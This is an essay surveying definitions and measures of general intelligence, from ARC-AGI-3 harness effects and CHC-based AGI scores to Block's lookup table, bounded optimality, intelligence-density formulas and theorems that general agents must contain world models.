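With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The other harness let it use memory features OpenAI had designed for its models, so it also kept its hidden reasoning from move to move, and the software condensed long histories instead of losing them. This mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% with the fuller memory even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". OpenAI found a similar effect with its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness in that test discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually deleted the oldest moves, so the model had to work out the game again and again.

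Comparisons that ignore the harness can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness.

Which of Astra's scores is fairer depends on what we count as the system. A person playing the games remembers what she was thinking a moment ago, and we don't regard that as outside help, so it seems reasonable to let a model do the same. But a harness can also contain its designers' ideas about the games. In the foundation's early tests, a harness built by a team at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. The higher score seems to reflect a strategy that the designers had found and that suited only some games.

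With the fuller memory, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize accepted that Astra had surpassed people on this measure but did not claim it was an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, which the real world often lacks.

In November 2026 the firm Artificial Analysis had nine models control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but none put any laundry into a washing machine. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100, and the best model, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71. Many people who would struggle with ARC-AGI-3 can load a washing machine. Both tests use tasks that people can do, but they give very different impressions of the same model, so deciding to use human abilities doesn't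 settle which abilities to test.

### A theory of human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) try to settle which environments count by using a psychological theory. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. They start from humans because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which most modern IQ tests follow. It places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. An AI is scored from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

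This is more systematic than picking tasks one at a time, and it makes a system's weaknesses easier to see. But researchers using the theory still have to make some choices. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities from one version of the theory, including smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten domains suited to a digital system, so a model isn't marked down for being unable to do physical tasks such as loading a washing machine.

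Someone also has to decide how to combine the scores. If a system gets 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth, a plain average gives it 90%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives it 0%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) interprets the theory as requiring adequate ability in every domain, since people with an extreme weakness in one usually have trouble functioning. It therefore tries a range of formulas that penalise weak domains to different degrees.

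A more basic doubt is whether the theory applies to machines at all. Psychologists based it on which test scores rise and fall together in people, and those patterns may not hold in machines, as McCarthy's example of repeating digits suggests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) considers it an open question whether the adapted test items measure the same property in machines as in humans, and notes that the theory's success with people can't answer it.

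### Whether human intelligence is general

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, reject the assumption behind such definitions. They argue that people are not general at all. Evolution made us good at what we needed to survive, and we mistake this for generality because we can't see our own blind spots. Their main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human player ever, but a program running on an ordinary modern computer can beat him easily. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that people in general are bad at it.

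Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. They argue that a brain is general in the way a universal computer is, because given enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, but say it would make little difference if true, because real people have limited time, memory and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

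The last argument applies to every finite system, so it can't show that humans are more specialised than anything else. Almost all possible problems are like the 100-bit sequences without a pattern, where no learner beats guessing, so any finite system handles only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The chess example is better evidence that humans are specialised, because chess has plenty of structure and people still exploit it poorly compared with a program. But people wrote the program, and human abilities look much broader if we count a person together with the tools she can build.

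Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no-free-lunch theorems against Legg and Hutter, arguing that strong ability across all computable environments isn't feasible with finite resources. A system that divided its energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. But an agent can get a high universal intelligence score without doing well everywhere, because Legg and Hutter weight environments unequally, and a small number of simple ones can carry most of the total weight. The theorems in their usual form assume equal weights.

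Instead of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns. Including tasks that humans can't do would give credit for abilities such as echolocation, which tests built around people usually miss. But they leave it to others to define which tasks are useful, suggesting economic value or agreement in society as possible standards. Either would bring human interests back into the choice.

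### A choice without people

Somebody has to choose the environments, but none of these arguments shows that the choice must be human. Chollet's idea of measuring learning relative to stated prior knowledge would work just as well if that knowledge were different. A version of ARC for bats could, in principle, assume knowledge of echoes.

Two of ARC-AGI-3's rules for choosing games and levels already work without human players. Its developers judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. They also aimed to exclude levels that a player pressing keys at random would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

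The human baseline could also be replaced with the foundation's estimate of the fewest actions a player who already understood the game would need to finish it. Suppose that estimate is 10 for some level, the human baseline is 20 and an AI takes 16. The AI beats the human baseline but scores (10/16)², or 39%, against the shortest solution. Hardly anyone would score 100% on a first attempt, because exploring a new game takes extra actions, but this scale would rank a person, a program and an alien by the same standard.

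The human standard would remain only in the list of prior knowledge and the rule that at least two people in ten must be able to solve each game. These are sensible choices for a laboratory that wants to know how close a model is to human abilities, but they would be poor ones for judging a machine that resembles no human. A system that sensed its surroundings by smell and had never needed the idea of a solid object might fail every game for reasons unrelated to how well it learns.

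Before seeing any results, a tester of such a machine could publish a fixed procedure for choosing the environments, such as generating programs at random on a named reference machine. Repeating the test with several quite different reference machines would then show how much the choice of reference machine matters. The generalist in the example scores 0.244 on both reference machines. The specialist scores 0.25 on one and 0.125 on the other, so a tester who used only the first would have rated the specialist more intelligent.

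## Counting time, memory and knowledge

Two machines can behave identically in every environment a tester chooses and still work very differently. One might calculate each action as needed, while the other looks it up in a table filled in beforehand. Universal intelligence gives both the same score, because the formula depends only on what an agent does. Many people would say that only the first is intelligent, so some definitions also count the time, memory or prior knowledge that a system uses.

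### A table with every answer

Suppose an environment sends one of 10 possible observations at each step, and a machine has to respond sensibly for 20 steps. A table can do this if it holds one action for every sequence of observations the machine might have received. It needs 10 entries for the first step, 100 for the second and 10²⁰ for the twentieth. At one byte per entry, the table would fill about 110 million one-terabyte disks, and a twenty-first step would require ten times as many.

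Chess needs a much larger table of this kind. If the opponent has about 30 possible moves each turn, the table for a 40-move game needs about 10⁵⁹ entries. In 1950, Claude Shannon considered a smaller table, a dictionary that lists the right move for each position, and estimated that it would need roughly 10⁴³ entries. The dictionary is smaller because many sequences of moves lead to the same position, and the best move rarely depends on how the players got there.

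Shannon's search for perfect play needs only a short program to do the same job as the dictionary, but it would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ years to choose a move. The dictionary would answer as soon as the machine found the right entry. A definition that counted only time would therefore favour the dictionary, and one that counted only program length would favour the search, although nobody could use either.

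In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a table. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour, and keeps those in which one speaker always replies sensibly. To give the replies a consistent personality, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on.

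The list is finite, because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so many in an hour. But Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculates that a table covering every 100-word conversation in a 10,000-word vocabulary would have 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

### Whether behaviour can define intelligence

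Block thought his machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", and used it as a counterexample to a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He chose the word "capacity" to make the definition as strong as he could. Paralysed people and clever people who pretend to be stupid still have this capacity, so they are not counterexamples. Because his machine has it too, Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view he called psychologism.

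This view doesn't require an intelligent system to work like a human. Block imagined Martians who behave just as we do but whose minds process information quite differently. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He ruled out only certain kinds of process, such as looking up replies that someone else thought of.

Block denied that the intelligence of every machine belongs to its programmers. He argued that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could produce things its makers never thought of. If his own machine makes a clever pun, however, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it in the list. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant play is no evidence of his own ability.

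*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its internal processes. This claim is easiest to defend if the conversation continues past the first hour, when the machine has nothing left to say. Block could answer that the programmers can prepare a table for any fixed length, but no finite table covers conversations of every length. A definition that requires sensible replies in conversations of unlimited length would therefore exclude every such table by behaviour alone.

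People don't meet that definition either, because they get tired and eventually die. It seems reasonable to say that a person *could* go on replying sensibly if she lived forever and had enough paper for notes, but we believe this because of what we know about how people think, so we are again relying on internal processes.

Limiting memory rules out Block's table, since a table covering an hour of conversation wouldn't fit in the universe. An hour of good conversation from a real machine is therefore strong evidence of a process that uses less memory. This doesn't refute Block, because his argument only needs a possible machine that the definition would wrongly classify as intelligent, even if nobody could build it.

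To exclude the machine, we have to include the memory limit in the definition. We could define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly using no more than a stated number of bits. Two systems with the same behaviour could then differ in intelligence because one uses more memory, so we concede Block's main point if we adopt this definition. The concession is fairly small, since we can measure a system's memory without understanding how it works. But no single limit suits every task. A limit of a trillion bits would rule out a table of hour-long conversations but still allow a table that plays perfect noughts and crosses.

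### The best program for a given machine

The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed in 1995 that we judge an agent by comparing its program with the others its machine could run. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if it runs the best one:

best program = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run.

Here V(l, M, E) is the utility of what happens when machine M runs program l in environment E.

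Russell and Subramanian use the example of an automated mail sorter, which has to read the address on each letter and choose a bin before the next letter arrives. A *perfectly rational* sorter would choose the best bin immediately, given what its camera shows. No machine can do this, because reading takes time. A *calculatively rational* sorter eventually works out what the right choice would have been at the start, but by then the letter may have gone. Russell and Subramanian say that a calculatively rational chess program may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to find the right move. A *metalevel rational* sorter picks the best way of analysing each letter, but picking also takes time and can be harder than reading the address.

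Bounded optimality avoids these problems by comparing whole programs. Suppose a quick reading takes 0.2 seconds and is right 80% of the time, while a careful reading takes 0.9 seconds and is right 95% of the time. Half the gaps between letters last 0.5 seconds and half last 1.3 seconds, and the sorter can't tell in advance which is coming. When the gap ends, the sorter uses its latest answer.

| Program | Correct in short gaps | Correct in long gaps | Average |
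|---|---|---|---|
| Quick reading only | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Careful reading only | 0% | 95% | 47.5% |
| Quick reading, then careful reading | 80% | 95% | 87.5% |

The third program is the best of the three, though it still puts one letter in eight into the wrong bin. Another action would have been better for each of those letters, but that counts against the program only if some other program on the same machine would do better overall. Russell and Subramanian ask for the best program because designers control programs, not individual actions, and because a standard that no program can meet is little help to them. On a processor half as fast, the careful reading would never finish in time, and the quick reading alone would do just as well.

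In Russell and Subramanian's framework, an agent does nothing while it is still thinking, but the environment keeps running, so the sorter needs no separate penalty for slowness. In universal intelligence, the environment pauses until the agent acts, however long the action takes to compute.

Limits can also change what the best program does. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. If players with unlimited reasoning power know how many rounds they will play, their only stable strategy is to betray each other in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite a proof that mostly cooperative play can be stable if each player is a machine with a limited number of internal states.

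To apply the definition, a designer needs to know which programs the machine can run, how the environment behaves and how much each result is worth. In the mail example, this includes the accuracy of each reading and the lengths of the gaps. The designer must also find the best program among a huge number of candidates, and Russell and Subramanian show how to do this only for a simple class of machines. They offer a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*, which ignores constant factors in speed, as computer scientists often do when they compare algorithms. Some programs meet this standard whatever the time pressure, so their designer doesn't have to know the deadlines, but still has to know a good deal about the task.

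Bounded optimality doesn't measure how intelligent a system is. A simple thermostat that can run only four programs is bounded-optimal if it runs the one that keeps the room near the setting. Block's table could also be bounded-optimal on a machine with enough memory to hold it. Russell and Subramanian suggested defining AI as the study of bounded optimality, particularly for complex environments and reasonably powerful machines, a focus that would leave out the thermostat. They admitted that this definition might not last.

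### Adapting with too little knowledge

Wang is interested in systems whose designers can't predict what the systems will face. He defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. This definition involves three requirements, which we can illustrate with a repair robot on a ship.

- **Finite capacity:** The robot can remember and work out only so much, so it has to manage its memory and processing time. If it thinks about every possible cause of a leak, it will have no time to consider anything else.
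- **Real-time operation:** New tasks can arrive at any moment, and each has some time limit. A pump may fail while the robot is mending a lamp, and a perfect plan for the pump is worthless once the ship has sunk.
- **Openness to new tasks:** The robot can't refuse a task because of its content, provided that it can take in the request. Someone may ask it to repair a device that nobody on board has seen before, or tell it something that contradicts what it believes.

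A pocket calculator meets only the first requirement. Its capacity is limited but always sufficient, because it accepts only problems for which it already has a procedure. This is why Wang thinks "insufficient" is a stronger condition than "limited".

Wang defines adaptation as using past experience to predict the future and to decide how to allocate limited resources. Adaptation doesn't have to succeed. If the robot learns how pumps behave in warm water and the ship then sails into the Arctic, its new habits may make things worse, but it has still adapted. Wang considers a fixed ability the opposite of intelligence, and calls it instinct in animals and computation in computers. He accepts that a fixed ability is often better in a stable environment, and that neither intelligence nor a fixed ability works in a completely unpredictable one.

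Block's machine fails Wang's definition because its programmers supplied an answer to everything, so it has never lacked knowledge of what to say. It can still *appear* to learn, since if an interrogator teaches it a new word, the stored conversations will include sensible later uses of that word. We have to know what is inside the machine to see that its answers were supplied in advance, so Wang's definition also supports Block's view that behaviour isn't enough.

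AIXI lacks knowledge too, since it starts without knowing which environment it is in, but it has unlimited computing power to consider every possibility. Wang argues that people don't usually regard this as an intelligent way to solve a problem, and notes that all the intelligence tests he knows of have a time limit. Legg and Hutter considered adding resource limits to the definition "either superfluous, or wrong", because we don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. They have a point about some resources, such as food, since we wouldn't call a chess player less intelligent for eating more than her opponent. But time matters when the environment keeps changing while the agent computes, as the mail sorter example shows.

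Wang also objects that in AIXI's framework an agent's actions can change its rewards but not its environment. This is true only in the sense that the environment's underlying rules stay the same. The agent can still change its situation, and therefore what its next action will do, as it does when it climbs a playground slide.

Wang prefers bounded optimality to AIXI, but objects that it selects from a given set of programs, while an intelligent system must build new procedures as problems arise. This objection seems too strong, because the set contains every program the machine can run, including programs that build procedures. The more important difference is that Russell and Subramanian's designer must describe the environment well enough to compare programs in it. Wang's designer needs no such description, but has no formula for comparing two systems. Wang says intelligence comes in degrees,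 so that one system may adapt more efficiently than another, but he doubts that a fixed set of problems can measure those degrees.

### Thórisson's amendment

In *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, Thórisson (2020) calls Wang's definition the most important one so far, but thinks "adaptation" is too broad because it also covers sand taking the shape of a bucket and species changing by natural selection. He proposes defining intelligence as *discretionarily constrained* adaptation under insufficient knowledge and resources, meaning that the system itself, or someone else, can freely add constraints on how it adapts. Nobody can do this with natural selection. But we can ask someone to wash the dishes without breaking them, or to finish before noon, and a teacher can decide to mark her students' work by noon so that she has the afternoon free to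 write.

Wang had already excluded natural selection by requiring a single system to adapt within its lifetime. The amendment is still useful because it suggests testing a system by adding an arbitrary constraint to a task it can already do and seeing whether it finds another way. The tester doesn't have to put the constraint into words. For example, she could reward a crow for getting food out of a box, then withhold the reward whenever it uses its beak.

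Thórisson argues that intelligent systems have to create new sequences of actions, because an hour's walk through a city involves too many combinations of circumstances to store responses for in advance. He calls these sequences programs, and wrote that nobody yet knew how to make machines that create new ones effectively. Language models now write new computer programs on request and can follow added constraints, such as using less memory. Whether they satisfy the rest of the definition depends partly on what we count as the system. A model with fixed weights can use what a person tells it during a conversation, but it keeps nothing afterwards unless other software stores it.

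### Independent outputs per bit

In April 2026 Choi proposed a formula that rewards a system for doing many different things with a short description. Its *intelligence density* is

density = log₂ N / C,

where C is the length in bits of the system's program and stored data, and N is the number of independent outputs it can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one gives almost no help in describing the other. A system *knows* a domain if N grows without limit as the domain gets larger, while C stays the same.

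A lookup table does badly on this measure. If it has m entries of b bits each, its density is log₂ m / (m × b), which falls as the table grows. If each of the 10²⁰ entries for the twentieth step of the earlier table holds an independent 100-bit reply, the density is about 66 / 10²², or less than 10⁻²⁰. For the table of 100-word conversations, Choi calculates a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

The ordinary method of multiplication does much better. Choi estimates that its rules and the 10 × 10 multiplication table together take about 800 bits. There are 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers, so the density is roughly 6.6n / 800, which is about 0.08 for ten-digit numbers and 8 for thousand-digit numbers. It keeps rising with n, so the method counts as knowing multiplication. By counting description length, Choi distinguishes a table from a rule even when both give the same answers. The formula also replaces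 a fixed memory limit with one that depends on the size of the domain.

But the formula gives high scores to some very simple systems, such as a program that repeats whatever anyone types. Long random messages have nothing in common, so their echoes are independent outputs, and the number of possible echoes grows without limit while the program stays the same. If the program takes 100 bits, it has eight times the density of the multiplication method on inputs of the same size. Choi accepts that a source of truly random outputs technically passes too, and says that correctness must decide such cases. But an echo is a poor reply in conversation and the right output when the task is copying, so whether the echo program counts as intelligent depends on the choice of tasks, which the formula doesn't specify.

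Choi also leaves out running time and working memory, so Shannon's search for perfect play satisfies the definition even though it would never finish choosing its first move. The formula does not count how a system acquired its rules either. A program that learned multiplication from a few examples gets the same score as an equally long program whose programmer wrote in the method. Choi leaves the acquisition of rules to later work and suggests that universal intelligence may measure it.

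### Useful information and physical cost

Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, adds a physical cost and tries to count only information that helps a system. The paper measures three quantities:

- **Adaptive reach** is the average probability that the system succeeds, over a chosen range of environments.
- **Useful structure** is I(M; Z | H), the number of bits that the system's internal state M provides about Z, the future conditions that matter for its goal, beyond what H already provides. H is the raw record of what the system has observed and done in the current episode.
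- **Acquisition efficiency** is the increase in useful structure divided by the energy that the system dissipates while learning.

In a worked example, three agents each observe two random bits. One bit determines which action is safe, and the other is irrelevant. The first agent learns the rule and stores only the relevant bit, the second stores both bits in a table, and the third stores only the irrelevant bit. Djordjevic calculates the energy from the physical minimum for erasing a bit, which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

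| Agent | Useful structure | Bits erased | Efficiency | Adaptive reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 1 bit | 16 | 0.0625 | 1.00 |
| Lookup table | 1 bit | 24 | 0.0417 | 0.54 |
| Noise memoriser | 0 bits | 16 | 0 | 0.00 |

The lookup table has as much useful structure as the rule. It is less efficient only because Djordjevic assumes that it erases three bits per episode and the rule learner two. Real computers use far more energy than the physical minimum, which could easily hide such a difference. The table also has lower reach, because it does badly in environments with more irrelevant bits. A complete table like Block's would have no such gaps, so its only disadvantage would be the energy needed to fill it.

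Djordjevic points out that a trained system has an acquisition efficiency of zero once it stops learning, but doesn't consider its intelligence to be zero, because the system can still have high reach and plenty of useful structure.

A harder case for Djordjevic's definition involves two detectives who have heard every witness. Taken together, the testimony leaves only one possible culprit. One detective works out who it is after an hour of thought, while the other does not. In information theory, evidence that settles a question already contains the answer, however long it takes someone to work it out. The testimony is part of H, so neither detective's internal state can add any information about the culprit. Both have zero useful structure on this question, and the first detective's hour of thought has an efficiency of zero. The paper's own example avoids the problem by treating the history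 as empty. The first detective would have a higher adaptive reach if she solved more cases than her colleague, but adaptive reach measures success, as Legg and Hutter's score does.

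## Getting from a score to a mechanism

We can find out that one detective solves more cases than another without learning how either thinks. But someone who wants to build a detective needs to know how it should work inside, and a score leaves most of that unspecified. Some researchers have therefore tried to prove that any system with a high enough score must contain certain parts.

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, described three levels for explaining a system that processes information. The *computational* level covers what the system computes and why, the *algorithmic* level covers the steps it follows and how it represents its data, and the *hardware* level covers the physical machinery. His example was a cash register, which computes sums. It can add decimal digits column by column and carry, or it can add in binary, and it can use toothed wheels or transistors for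 either method.

Universal intelligence and AIXI's formula both belong to the computational level. The formula determines the right action, but no machine could finish computing it. Bounded optimality defines the best program for given hardware without describing that program. A designer needs the algorithmic level, and knowing what a system has to compute sometimes narrows the choice of algorithm. McCarthy's claim about alpha-beta is an example, since it ties good play under limited time to a particular way of searching.

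### A list of parts taken from people

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, tried to list the parts directly. He divided a general intelligence into five successive levels: code, sensory modalities (such as vision), concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He thought the parts depend on one another as organs do. Removing a person's heart stops the whole body rather than making it less efficient. He blamed much of AI's earlier failure on the search for a single principle, such as logic or parallel processing. Someone who knows that a bicycle consists of atoms, he wrote, still doesn't know which atoms to use or where to put them.

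The list comes largely from human cognition, and Yudkowsky recognised the risk. He called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template", and didn't consider humans good examples of minds in general. But he also warned against leaving out human features too quickly. For example, he cites evidence that the brain area specialised for recognising faces also helps people acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise, so a machine designed without an equivalent might lose more than face recognition.

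The human example alone can't show which parts are necessary for intelligence. Early AI programs had no senses and didn't become generally intelligent, but Yudkowsky admits that the same reasoning could be used to argue that intelligence requires walking on two legs. He relied instead on specific hypotheses about what the senses contribute to thought. Language models trained only on text have since learned to write programs and answer exam questions, which is evidence against a strong version of his view, unless text itself counts as a kind of sense. To show that every intelligent system needs a particular part, one would have to show that the required performance is impossible without it.

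### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby attempted such a derivation in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A *regulator* keeps outcomes steady despite disturbances, as an airport's control tower does when it snows. They hoped to work out what a brain has to do as a regulator, just as hydraulic engineers can work out what a heart has to do as a pump.

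In their theorem, the state of the system s and the regulator's response r together determine an outcome z. Regulation is as good as possible when the outcomes have the lowest possible *entropy*, a measure of how much they vary:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), summed over outcomes z.

If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by using one response more and the other less, making the two outcomes more unequal in frequency. The best regulator therefore produces only one outcome from each state. If several responses produce that outcome, the simplest such regulator always uses the same one, so its response is a fixed function of the state, r = h(s). Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model of the system.

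This is a very weak kind of model. Suppose a photographer keeps a darkroom dark by leaving the blind closed. The room is dark whatever the weather, so the blind satisfies the theorem and counts as a model of the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem only shows that the regulator acts deterministically, possibly taking the same action in every state. A low entropy also doesn't mean the outcome is good, since a heating system that lets the pipes freeze every night has an entropy of 0.

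More than 1,700 later works cite Conant and Ashby's paper, according to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, but readers dispute whether it proves what its title claims. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators aren't models, and say only that these are unnecessarily complex. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth wrote that the paper might have the most misleading title and summary he had ever seen on a maths paper. A model usually reconstructs the values of a system's variables, but a good regulator in Conant and Ashby's sense need not do so.

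Wentworth gives a condition under which an optimal regulator that is also as small as possible does have to build an internal model. The idea is that a limit on how much information the regulator can carry forward may force it to use one. Suppose a taxi driver explores a city for a year, then has to work from memory and learns each destination only when a passenger gets in. She can't remember everything she saw and doesn't know which facts she will need, so her best choice is to remember something like a map.

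*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) extends the claim to every good regulator by changing what "model" means. It shows that whenever an agent keeps something within an acceptable range, such as a room's temperature between 19 °C and 25 °C, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment. These beliefs change consistently as the agent receives new sensor readings. But they may be trivial, so the theorem also covers simple robots that do their tasks with no apparent model. They also depend partly on the observer, as goals do in Dennett's account. A designer therefore can't conclude from this theorem that an agent needs any particular component.

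### What a general agent has to know

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour could come from reacting to the world directly. Richens and colleagues argue that an agent can't handle many long tasks this way. They define a world model as a set of estimates of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. This definition is more exact than usual. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply the term to things as different as video generators and learned simulators.

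Their theorem makes several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The agent has at least two actions and doesn't choose between them at random.
- The probabilities don't change over time.
- The agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so nothing it does is irreversible.

A goal specifies a state to reach or an action to take, now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form sequences, and the number of items in a sequence is its *depth*. An agent can also have a choice of sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

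The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of depth up to n, it only has to satisfy

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it),

where δ is the failure rate allowed. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.5, the agent must succeed at least 30% of the time.

### A robot in three rooms

Suppose a robot moves between a hall, a garden and a kitchen. If it goes forward from the hall, it climbs a wet ramp into the garden with probability 0.7, and otherwise slides into the kitchen. If it goes back from the hall, it always ends up in the kitchen. From the garden or the kitchen, either action returns it to the hall. An investigator can give the robot goals and watch what it does, but can't look inside it. She wants to know whether it has learned the 0.7 probability.

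She starts it in the kitchen and tells it to achieve either of two goals:

- go forward now, then try the ramp ten times and reach the garden *at most* k times;
- go back now, then try the ramp ten times and reach the garden *more than* k times.

Both first moves lead to the hall, so the robot loses nothing by either choice, and its choice reveals which goal it is pursuing. If k is 6, the robot has a 65% chance of getting more than six successes and a 35% chance of six or fewer, so a perfect robot goes back. If k is 7, the chance of seven or fewer is 62%, so it goes forward. The investigator uses the value of k where the robot switches to estimate the probability of success as (7 − ½)/10, or 0.65. With 100 tries instead of 10, the robot switches at k = 70, and the estimate is 0.695.

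An imperfect robot may switch a little too early or too late. If δ is 0.5, it can choose the less likely goal as long as that goal is at least half as likely as the other. Richens and colleagues prove that the error still has a limit:

|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each try adds two items to the goal, one for attempting the ramp and one for the result. The first move adds one more, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21.

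| Depth of goals | δ | Possible estimates of 0.7 | Limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| 21 | 0.5 | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 201 | 0 | 0.695 | 0.05 |
| 201 | 0.5 | 0.675 to 0.715 | 0.06 |

Longer goals force the robot to be more accurate because small differences in probability add up over many tries. Under the general formula, the error roughly halves when the goals are made four times as deep, or about twice as deep for nearly perfect agents. Even an agent that fails most of the time must contain an accurate model if it meets the bound for long enough goals. Its model can still leave out rare events. If a trapdoor opens once in 10,000 crossings, the robot can do very well at goals with ten crossings while treating its opening as impossible.

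Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. All of them failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked fairly well. For the agents with the most experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.032 with depth 100. But the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows only that an investigator can recover a model from behaviour. It doesn't show that agents built without a model acquire one.

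### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. If the robot is in the hall and wants to be in the garden one step later, it should go forward whether the ramp works 70% of the time or 7%, because going back never gets it there. Nobody could therefore work out the probability by watching it. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not contain any information about the exact probabilities. Similarly, a thermostat can turn on the heater whenever the room is cold without any estimate of how quickly the room will warm up.

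An agent that can pursue new goals in one environment may also need less knowledge than one that can adapt when the environment changes. Suppose a light and a siren in a factory always come on together. A robot can predict both without knowing which one triggers the other. If someone disconnected one of them, the robot would need to know this to predict what the other would do. Richens and Everitt showed earlier that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned which things cause which.

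### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops two of the assumptions by allowing agents to act at random and hiding the state of the world from them. For an agent that acts at random, the result requires δ to be below one half. Otherwise the agent could choose its first move by coin toss, do at least half as well as the best agent, and reveal nothing about its world model.

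Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent isn't random. The investigator could let the robot choose between reaching the garden on three tries in a row and sliding into the kitchen on a single try. The garden goal has a 34% chance and the kitchen goal 30%, so a perfect robot chooses the garden. If she asks for four garden visits in a row, the chance falls to 24% and the robot chooses the kitchen. From these two choices she can calculate that the probability of reaching the garden on a single try is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

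The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Even with a broken camera, the robot would have to contain the figure 0.7. Cifuentes explains that the goals concern the real state of the world, so the agent needs the real probabilities to choose between them, even though it may not be able to tell when it has achieved one. After choosing, it can wander at random until it has made enough tries, because there is no deadline. He notes that the result might fail if agents were penalized for being slow. It does fail if the goals concern only what the agent observes, because an agent with such goals may do perfectly well without a model of what lies behind its observations.

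### The diamond machine

For the robot, "reach the garden" has a definite meaning because somebody has already listed the states of its world. A machine in the real world has only its sensor readings. In his essay for MIRI, Soares argued that programmers couldn't bridge this gap even with unlimited computing power. His example is a machine that should make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. It runs on his imaginary computer the size of Jupiter, with internet access and robotic factories. The machine would have to do three things:

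- **Model the world:** use its sensor readings to build and refine a representation of the world.
- **Predict the world:** work out what would happen if it carried out each possible plan.
- **Rank the outcomes:** rate each predicted future by how much diamond it contains, and carry out a plan that leads to a highly rated one.

The machine could build models as AIXI does, by keeping the programs that reproduce its readings so far. If its goal were to maximise a reward, it could get the reward directly from each program's predictions, regardless of how the program worked internally.

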